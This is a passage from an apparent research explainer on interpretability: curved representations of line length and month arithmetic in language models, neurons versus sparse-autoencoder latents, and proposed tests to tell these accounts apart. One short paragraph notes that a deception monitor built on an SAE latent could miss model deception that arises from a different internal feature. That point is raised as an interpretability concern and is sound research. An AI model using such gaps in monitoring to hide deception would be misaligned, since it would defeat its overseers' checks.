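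A single head's score isn't enough to determine how many characters remain. In the circle example, the score is 0.995 both when two characters remain and when eight do. A second head whose score peaks at 15 characters would separate these cases, with scores of 0.90 and 0.97. Haiku's boundary heads likewise come in groups of about three with different offsets. One head in a group gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the sums of the group's outputs are evenly spaced along a curve.

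The final decision about whether to break the line depends much less on curvature. Late in the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word vary in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. A boundary calculated from average activations predicted real line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91. A single latent could represent this decision well, even though the model initially represents the underlying quantities on curves.

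Five heads in the first layer each write roughly along one ray, and adding their outputs produces the curve. Early in a line, each head attends to the previous newline, which indicates that the line is still short. Later, it spreads its attention over recent tokens and adjusts the estimate to account for their lengths. The five heads predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and 11 heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

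The researchers used their understanding of the mechanism to disrupt it. Some of the counting heads also attend to "@@", a marker in listings of code changes. Inserting it into the "aluminum" prompt drew attention away from the previous newline and disrupted the prediction, although the line length stayed the same. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tested had only a moderate effect, and the strings with the largest effects mostly resembled code or delimiters.

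### The same mechanism in latents

Gurnee and colleagues first found the mechanism through the latents of a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once. Ten of its 10 million latents cover the curve of character counts in overlapping ranges. One fires between about 35 and 55 characters and another between 45 and 65, and the ranges widen as the count grows. Usually two are active at a time. Together, the ten reconstruct the curve closely, with slight kinks near the decoder directions.

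A boundary head can be described in latents as a table of interactions. For example, its score rises when a latent for a current count of 35–50 characters is active and a latent for a previous line of 40–60 characters is active at the newline. With ten latents for each quantity, the table has 100 entries per head. A description of the curve needs little more than the size of one shift, so the table can be correct and still obscure a simple operation. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra detail a "complexity tax".

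However, the researchers might not have found the curve without the latents. They had first tried to understand the behaviour using only classifiers and interventions, and made little progress. They didn't yet know that the model represents line width separately from the current count, or that it does so only at newlines. The latents were also hard to interpret from the examples that activated them most strongly. Dozens seemed vaguely related to newlines, and their differences became clear only on text with controlled line widths.

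Crosscoders of three sizes divided the curve into similar ranges. This is evidence against the worry, based on Michaud and colleagues' model, that larger dictionaries will keep tiling a manifold more finely. Some splitting did occur, since three latents covered roughly the same range of counts, with one activating more strongly on long lines and another on counts close to the limit.

The study covers only one model, whose weights are not public. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the same representation in open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They report that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it predicts newlines.

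### Months that become numbers

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than turning August halfway around the circle of months.

Llama's mistakes fit this explanation. Rotation works the same way whether or not the answer passes December, but Llama was much less accurate when it did. With January counted as 1, Llama answered 100 percent of month questions correctly when the sum was at most 12, 68 percent when it was between 13 and 24, and 31 percent when it was larger.

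Feucht and colleagues looked for where the calculation happens using distributed alignment search, the method from the previous section that learns which subspace holds a variable. They copied the starting month or the number of months from one prompt's last token to another's. Copying either one just before the neurons of layer 18 changed the answer as expected more than 95 percent of the time. Just after them, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and copying the subspace for the answer began to work instead. Llama therefore seems to combine the two inputs in that layer.

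The circle of months was present across layers at the token for the month's name. At the last token, where Llama does the calculation, the researchers couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. They searched only the five main components of the activations, so they could have missed a smaller circle.

Swapping activations between tasks gave stronger evidence. When the researchers copied the subspace for the sum from "6+8=" into a month question, Llama answered February. Across all swaps in this direction, it gave the expected month about as often as it answers ordinary month questions correctly. Copying in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, tended to produce 14. More than 60 percent of these swaps produced the expected sum or, for an unknown reason, that sum plus 100. Month questions with sums of 9 and 21 both have the answer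 September, but copying from them produced different numbers, so the activation contained more than a position on a twelve-month circle.

Llama often gets the sum right even when its answer is wrong. For example, it answers "twenty months after October" incorrectly, but a swap into an addition prompt can produce the correct sum, 30. Swaps from month questions that it had answered incorrectly produced the correct sum 63 percent of the time. Many of its mistakes therefore arise when it converts the sum back into a month.

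### Adding numbers on circles

Llama uses circles for this addition, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On a circle with period $T$, the number $n$ lies at an angle of $360^\circ \times n/T$, so adding two numbers means adding their angles. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* uses 6 + 8 as an example.

| Period | Angle of 6 | Angle of 8 | Angle of the sum | Numbers up to 30 at that angle |
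|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | All even numbers |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | 4, 9, 14, 19, 24, 29 |
| 10 | 216° | 288° | 144° | 4, 14, 24 |
| 20 | 108° | 144° | 252° | 14 |

The circle with period 100 could distinguish all the numbers up to 100 by itself, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it. They lie on opposite sides of the circle with period 2. When Feucht and colleagues turned off two neurons that respond to whether the sum is odd or even, probability moved from the correct month to its neighbours.

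In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of the layer, write mainly to the subspace for the sum. Turning them off lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 percent, while turning off all the other neurons in the layer lowered it only to 86 percent. The 28 neurons fall into groups. The activations in each group repeat with one of the periods, and the group writes to the circle with the same period. For months, weekdays and hours, the model uses mostly subsets of the same 28 neurons.

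Each neuron in Llama multiplies two dot products, after passing one through a nonlinear function. On the calendar and clock questions, about 17 of the 28 use one product to read the starting point and the other to read the number added. Multiplication is useful here because adding angles requires it:

$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a\cos b - \sin a\sin b$$

In an idealised version, one neuron could compute each product on the right, and the difference would be a coordinate of the sum. Some of the real neurons mix both inputs in both dot products, but the outputs of each group still add up to a vector that points towards the correct sum. The neurons' responses repeat with the period of their circle, so what the layer computes depends on position around that circle.

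Steering provides weaker support. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes to read the circles from addition prompts, then used the probes to change the sum in month questions. Llama's answers shifted to the matching months, but only when they enlarged the circles to ten times their natural size. They haven't explained how later layers convert 14 to February, and they didn't study questions that count backwards.

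Llama therefore seems not to use the order of the months around their circle in these questions. It still has to convert August to 8, but it could do this from any representation that distinguishes the twelve months. This is compatible with Engels and colleagues' finding that moving a day to another position on the weekday circle changes the answer.

A network also doesn't always form circles when it learns addition. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) examined number embeddings in transformers trained on addition. After training on nine-digit sums, the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999 formed a circle arranged by last digit, and a two-dimensional probe identified the last digit with 84 percent accuracy. The probe's accuracy was 11 percent, close to chance, after training on three-digit sums.

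Feucht and colleagues found the module with probes and neurons rather than an SAE, but the SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained one layer later in the same model may show part of the same geometry. Some of these SAEs' latents peak every ten years. They fit poorly as tiles of a curve of years, but each would cover a single arc of a circle with period 10.

### What the neuron findings add

Simple units can read and write a curve in activation space. The strongest case for such units comes from researchers who think neurons are interpretable without a second network such as an SAE.

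Cammarata's argument against superposition depends partly on whether later neurons use a combination of signals. In 2019, Cammarata and Olah found that a car detector in an image model seemed to spread its signal across dog neurons, and they interpreted this as the model storing cars in superposition. Cammarata now thinks that interpretation was wrong, because nothing later in the network uses the combined signal from those neurons.

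According to Cammarata, most neurons that seem to detect several different things started with one and expanded to related ones. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself". Similarly, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. These weak responses fit the view that activation measures closeness to a concept better than the view that it measures how strongly the concept is present, since a text about steam engines can be related to the *Titanic* without being partly about it.

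Weak responses may have little effect on the model's predictions, however. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, turned off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the expert blocks of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which raised its loss by only 2.9 percent. But inneratom-ai points out that this test left a block of always-active neurons untouched. If those are counted, the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons rather than 7.8 percent. The paper also found that short descriptions of neurons predicted whether they would fire in a passage, as opposed to random text, with 95 percent accuracy.

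A neuron can also seem to have one function or several, depending on whether researchers look at its inputs or its output. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that responds to two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds the token "John" in both cases. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which supports the idea that at least the directions neurons write to are global.

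None of this rules out curves, because of how neurons work. A neuron contributes

$$a(x)\,d$$

where $d$ is a fixed vector and the number $a(x)$ depends on the activation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. In the simplest kind of neuron, $a(x)$ is a dot product with one direction, cut off at a threshold. Like a latent's value, it can therefore measure strength if the activations vary along that direction, or closeness to the middle of an arc if they lie on a circle.

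The output vector is also compatible with both accounts. It can add a whole feature, or it can supply one piece of a curve, as the nearly straight outputs of Haiku's counting heads do. Llama's odd-sum neuron would pass a test for having one main function, since "fires when the sum is odd" describes it well. But when the sum is 15, for example, the neuron only helps set the position on the circle with period 2, so describing each neuron separately would leave out how the groups of neurons add together. Tigges and colleagues expected that if neurons weren't useful units, the meaningful units might be clusters of neurons, directions or manifolds. Llama's addition module has clusters and circles as well as neurons that are easy to describe.

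### The features an SAE finds

An SAE divides up activations, but a mechanism consists of weights that act on them, so the features an SAE finds may not be the ones the model uses. Heimersheim raises this problem in *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features...* and argues that a model's features should be recognisable from its weights. One proposed test is to give someone five real SAE features and five invented ones with similar properties, and see whether they can pick out the real ones without using the dataset.

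Suppose a language model was never trained on Wikipedia. An SAE trained on the model's activations for Wikipedia articles could still learn a latent for Wikipedia's citation style, because that latent helps compress those activations. In Heimersheim's view, the citation style wouldn't be a feature of the model, because the model has no direction dedicated to it.

The difference could matter for safety. In another of Heimersheim's examples, an SAE has a latent for strategic deception in games, but the model's own feature concerns power dynamics. A monitor based on the latent would miss deception that comes from the power-dynamics feature in other settings.

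The latents for line length do better on this test, because boundary heads transform their directions in a regular way and a random head doesn't. But a boundary head shifts the whole curve, so ten latents centred on other counts would show the same regularity. The weights confirm that the model uses the curve, but not that it uses the crosscoder's particular division of the curve into ten latents.

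An SAE trained on Llama's activations could learn accurate latents for the months, and a researcher could arrange their directions into the correct circle. The SAE's loss measures only reconstruction and sparsity, so it would be just as low if no later weights used the order of the months. With only these latents, the researcher might reasonably conclude that Llama adds months by rotating around the circle.

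## Tests that can separate the accounts

Tracing weights, as researchers did in Haiku and Llama, takes a detailed study of a single behaviour. A quicker test needs a measurement that should differ between the two accounts. Reconstruction error isn't one, because an SAE can fit a circle closely with many separate directions. Suppose the SAE uses one latent at a time for each point on the circle, with the best-fitting value. Four evenly spaced directions explain 82 percent of the variance, 8 explain 95 percent, 16 explain 98.7 percent and 32 explain 99.7 percent. Someone who saw only the last figure could easily conclude that the network has 32 separate features.

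Clustered data cause the opposite problem. If weekday activations gather at seven points, an SAE can reconstruct them with seven latents, one active at a time, whether the network treats the days as seven unrelated labels or as seven positions on a circle. Fel and colleagues had the same problem with the image model DINOv3. Reconstruction improved whenever they allowed more blocks, more active blocks or larger blocks, so they couldn't use it to determine which design was right.

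### When the data don't determine the directions

A decomposition is identifiable if the data allow only one answer, apart from the order of the latents. Even activations that all point the same way don't meet this condition, because two latents leaning to opposite sides can rebuild them perfectly. If those latents lean 80 degrees away from the activations, a second SAE can use latents that lean in another sideways direction, so that the largest cosine between the two SAEs' directions is only about 0.03. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* proves that this largest cosine can be made as small as you like for TopK SAEs with at least two active latents.

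In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) proved a result that supports the opposite conclusion. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ features from a fixed list, that every combination of $K$ features occurs with enough variety in its values, and that the activation determines the features' values. Under these assumptions, they show that no other exact description can use fewer features per activation, and that one with a shorter list must sometimes use at least twice as many.

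This theorem doesn't apply to a circle, because when $K$ is 2 or more it requires any three directions in the list to be linearly independent, and three directions in one plane never are. That excludes both the ring of eight latents and the four axis latents. The theorem therefore shows that the answer is unique if the sparse-sum account is true, but it can't show that the account is true, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge.

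Other guarantees have similar conditions. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) proves that nearly perpendicular directions can be recovered exactly if there is a gap between the values of present features and the false readings of absent ones. A latent that tiles a curve has no such gap, because its value falls smoothly to zero at the edge of its arc. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) cites a proof that a TopK SAE with exact sparsity and zero error has unique directions. The proof must require more than zero error on the observed activations, since the leaning latents also achieve that. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers don't yet understand well whether real SAEs learn dictionaries that meet such conditions.

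A practical check is to train SAEs on different texts and compare their directions, as Peng and colleagues did for two text embedding models. Between 26 and 59 percent of directions had a match in an SAE trained on other data, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For PCA directions, the share was usually zero and never above 15 percent. The data do constrain the SAE directions, but a large share still depends on the training set.

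### Counting bits

Another way to compare descriptions is the minimum description length principle, which favors whichever of two equally accurate descriptions takes fewer bits. For example, specifying a position on a circle as an angle, to one part in 64, takes $\log_2 64 = 6$ bits.

An SAE might instead have 16 latents around the circle, with two active at a time and four distinguishable levels for the ratio between their values. If only neighbours can fire together, there are 16 possible pairs and 16 × 4 = 64 positions, so specifying one again takes 6 bits. If any two latents can fire together, there are 120 pairs and 480 combinations, so specifying one takes about 8.9 bits.

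The difference of 2.9 bits comes from knowing the geometry, meaning which latents are next to each other. Someone who has only a list of 16 separate concepts needs those extra bits for every activation. Sixteen latents can form 15!/2 different rings, so stating their order once takes about 39 bits. Knowing the geometry therefore saves bits overall from the 14th activation onwards.

The extra cost grows with the dictionary. In this table, the precision stays at one part in 64.

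| Latents on the circle | Ratio levels | Bits if only neighbours fire together | Bits if any pair may fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 6 | 6.6 |
| 8 | 8 | 6 | 7.8 |
| 16 | 4 | 6 | 8.9 |
| 32 | 2 | 6 | 10.0 |

If the 16 latents were independent features that occurred in every combination, 8.9 bits would be the correct description length and a ring order would save nothing. A researcher can therefore record which pairs fire together and check how many bits the ring saves. But any restriction on the pairs saves some bits, including the restrictions produced by a tree of broad and narrow concepts. The result supports a circle only if the ring saves more bits than a tree or a shuffled ring does.

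*Interpretability as Compression* applied the principle to SAEs. If $L_0$ latents are active out of $D$, and each value takes $B$ bits, a description takes at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits. For an SAE on GPT-2 with 65 active latents out of 25,000 and 7 bits per value, this comes to 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for sending all 768 numbers at the same precision. The SAE loses about 7 percent of the variance, so the comparison flatters it somewhat. Both accounts predict that an SAE will compress activations, so the saving doesn't favour either.

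The paper also requires that people be able to understand each latent separately, which makes the total description length the sum of the lengths for single latents. On the ring of 16, each latent is active on an eighth of the circle. Specifying which latents are active takes 8.7 bits when the 16 lengths are added, although naming one of the 16 neighbouring pairs takes only 4 bits. The sum would be the same for unrelated latents that were active equally often, so it can't reveal the geometry. The paper suggests decoders with a tree structure, in which the description length of one latent can depend on another.

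Counting bits corrects one bias of the sparsity penalty. Suppose two on/off features each occur in 10 percent of inputs, independently. An SAE could represent them with two latents, or with three, one for each feature alone and one for both together. The sparsity penalty is always lower with three latents because fewer are active at a time, but here three take slightly more bits per input than two, 0.95 compared with 0.94. If the features instead occur together in 8 percent of inputs, three latents take only 0.69 bits, while two still take 0.94. The shortest description therefore adds a latent for a combination only when the combination is common enough.

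In a test on handwritten digits, SAEs with equal reconstruction error learned different units depending on their width. Wide SAEs learned whole digits, and narrow ones learned small fragments. An SAE of intermediate width gave the shortest description, and its latents were pen strokes.

Fel and colleagues made the most direct comparison between the two accounts' units. They counted the bits needed to describe the active units, their coordinates, the remaining error and the dictionary itself. To decide how much error to allow, they degraded DINOv3's activations until its performance dropped. The activations could lose about 20 percent of their variance before classification got worse, but only about 10 percent before depth estimation did.

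Frequent co-occurrence could also explain why blocks of two to four directions took the fewest bits. Measuring how much a block's coordinates constrain one another would help tell the explanations apart. On a circle, fixing one coordinate leaves only two possible values for the other, while separate features vary freely.

### Five tests

Each of these tests changes or predicts something on which the accounts differ.

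| Test | Sparse-sum account | Curve or region account | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the dictionary and count the latents for one concept | The count levels off | The count keeps rising, and each latent covers a narrower range | A curve that also varies in intensity may need only a few latents |
| Keep the active latents but fix their values | The concept stays, but its degree disappears | Position survives to within one tile | On/off features and very fine tiles lose little under either account |
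| Move the decoder directions but keep the values | Once later layers adapt, any well-separated directions work | The original order works better, especially on new cases | The values alone may preserve the order |
| Raise one latent within its natural range | Its own concept grows in equal steps from any starting point | Values in between appear, and the effect depends on the starting point | Later layers can add thresholds under either account |
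| Predict values left out of the fitting | Separate features give no prediction | A point between two neighbours produces the missing value | A single graded direction also fills gaps |

Researchers have run parts of the first two tests. None of the studies discussed so far has run any of the other three in full on a language model's SAE latents.

### Enlarging the dictionary

For this test, a researcher trains SAEs of several sizes on the same activations and, for each size, finds the smallest group of latents that reproduces, say, 90 percent of a concept's variance. The concept needs many values, as years and colours do, because with weekdays the group could stop growing at seven latents under either account. If the group keeps growing as the SAEs get larger, and its latents cover ever narrower runs of neighbouring values, that favours a curve. If the group stops growing, the result is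 harder to interpret, because Michaud and colleagues found that SAEs stopped tiling toy shapes that also varied in distance from the origin.

The SAE also needs enough active latents at every size. Peng and colleagues tracked a latent for words beginning with "a". It covered the whole group in a small SAE, was replaced by latents for "ab", "ap" and so on in medium ones, and returned in the largest. This splitting disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active latents as the largest. A rising number of latents can therefore result from a tight limit on active latents, even without a curve.

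They also found that about 70 percent of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. They count this in favour of the sparse-sum account, but the same result would be expected if the latents were tiles. For example, if a ring of eight latents grows to 256, also a 32-fold increase, each old direction has a nearly identical new one.

The change is in when the latents fire. With exact values, the values of an old latent and its closest new counterpart correlate at only about 0.24, because the new latent covers a much narrower arc. Matching latents by activity is therefore the better test. By that measure, 60 percent of the latents in one model and 66 percent in the other had a match with a correlation of at least 0.7 in every larger SAE. So most of these latents were not tiles that later broke into much finer ones.

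Directions for related latents also became less similar as the number of latents grew. The median cosine between directions for words with different opening letters fell from 0.144 with 32,768 latents to 0.008 with 131,072. If latents were tiles, finer tiles should point in increasingly similar directions.

This is good evidence for the sparse-sum account across much of these dictionaries, with two reservations. In simulated data that really were sparse sums, 94 to 96 percent of latents persisted by activity, even with a stricter threshold of 0.8. The share was much lower in the real embeddings, although the simulation was much simpler. The figures also describe whole dictionaries, so a minority of concepts could still lie on finely tiled curves.

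### Fixing the values

A TopK SAE divides activation space into regions, each with its own set of active latents. *How Small Can We Go?* (2026) explains that the latents' values change linearly with the activation inside each region. Replacing every positive value with that latent's average collapses each region to a single point. The researcher then rescales the result to the original length, puts it back into the model, and checks how precisely the model's answers still reflect the concept.

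If one latent measures strength on a scale with 64 levels, its value carries all 6 bits, and fixing that value loses them all. The ring of 16 latents keeps 4 of its 6 bits, because the active pair still shows which sixteenth of the circle the position is in. The four axis latents keep only 2 bits, enough to identify the quadrant. A circle captured by only a few latents would therefore look much like a strength scale in this test, so the researcher needs to know how many latents share the concept before interpreting the result.

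In the closest published work, Quirke and colleagues trained new dictionaries with on/off values, so the latents themselves could also have changed. Bal ran the reverse experiment in a toy model, keeping the active latents and refitting their values. Neither study measured what happened to the shape of a concept.

### Moving the directions

In an experimental version of Mendel's rebuilding test, the researcher keeps every latent's value but gives each latent in a group a different decoder direction, for instance by swapping directions within the group. Later layers were trained on the old directions, so any change will make the model perform worse at first. The comparison is fair only after those layers have been trained equally on each arrangement, and the most informative measure is how well they handle cases left out of that training.

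For the idealised weekdays, two examples, such as Monday to Tuesday and Tuesday to Wednesday, determine a linear map of the plane. With the days in calendar order, this map also gives the correct next day for the other five. In alphabetical order, the same two examples give a map that sends Wednesday to a point between Tuesday and Wednesday instead of to Thursday. If later layers learned new days equally well in both arrangements, they wouldn't depend on the order of the directions.

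Peng and colleagues ran a related test that used only the latents' values and discarded their directions. They applied PCA to the values of 12 latents for months on all 366 dates, and to the values of 8 latents for colours on 374 colours. Both sets of values still traced curved shapes. The researchers correctly conclude that such shapes are compatible with separate features, but tiles would produce the same shapes because neighbouring tiles fire together. They also selected the latents by inspection, and they studied embeddings, which are a model's final output, so there were no later layers to test.

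*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses an SAE with a decoder frozen at random directions as a baseline. The encoder is trained with those directions fixed, so the values change as well as the directions.

### Turning up one latent

In a dose-response test, the researcher raises a latent in equal steps from zero to its highest natural value, on prompts where the concept starts at different values. The researcher measures the logits for a single next token, because probabilities and whole responses can create a threshold on their own. Miao and colleagues ran a similar test with graded ablations of a 3D-shape model, but they measured squared error, which can also create a threshold on its own.

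The most useful evidence is which answer rises, not the shape of the response. If a prompt puts the activation at Monday on the idealised circle and the researcher adds one unit of the Wednesday direction, the activation then points exactly at Tuesday. Its dot product with Tuesday's direction rises from 0.62 to 1.25, while its dot products with Monday's and Wednesday's both end at 0.78. If the days were separate features with perpendicular directions, the dot product with Tuesday's direction would stay at zero and the other two would each be 1.

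A small rise for Tuesday wouldn't do much to separate the accounts, because features that often occur together may have overlapping directions. Tuesday could overtake both other days only if the overlap were large enough to put the days in order, and the two accounts would then describe nearly the same geometry.

### Predicting values left out

Wurgaft and colleagues drew their curve through the average activation for every age, so the ages would have come out in order even if they were unrelated labels. Leaving some ages out of the fit removes this weakness. A researcher could fit the curve to the even ages, use it to calculate activations for the odd ages, put those activations into the model and check whether it outputs the odd ages.

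For the weekday circle, the point halfway along the straight line from Monday to Wednesday has a dot product of 0.62 with Tuesday and 0.39 with each end, so Tuesday scores highest even though it was left out of the fit. With seven perpendicular directions, the dot products are 0 with Tuesday and 0.5 with each end. The researcher should also fit a straight line to all the known values. If the line predicts the missing values as well as the curve does, the model may have just one graded direction.

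Part of this test has worked in a toy network, where Prieto and colleagues used a linear readout to recover the coordinates of cities left out when fitting it. But predicting positions is easier than controlling behaviour. Word statistics can put a missing month in the right place even if later layers never use the order of the months, so the model's answers are stronger evidence than the fit.

### One model, several answers

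These tests can give different results for different concepts in the same layer. The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B have latents for separate weekdays, for cold and extreme heat, and for a year's decade and last digit. Enlarging the dictionary might add nothing for temperature if two latents already cover the range. Fixing each active latent's value would erase most differences in temperature but leave many years distinguishable, because the decade and last digit together identify a year.

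The largest SAE that Peng and colleagues trained on Gemini embeddings contains a similar mixture. Its latents for opening letters are almost perpendicular and behave like separate features, while the values of its month latents trace a curve through the calendar. A result for weekdays is therefore weak evidence about sarcasm or citations. Researchers have mostly studied calendars, colours and numbers, where they had reason to expect a shape. To estimate how much of a model each account fits, they would have to choose concepts at random and run the tests before looking at any plots.
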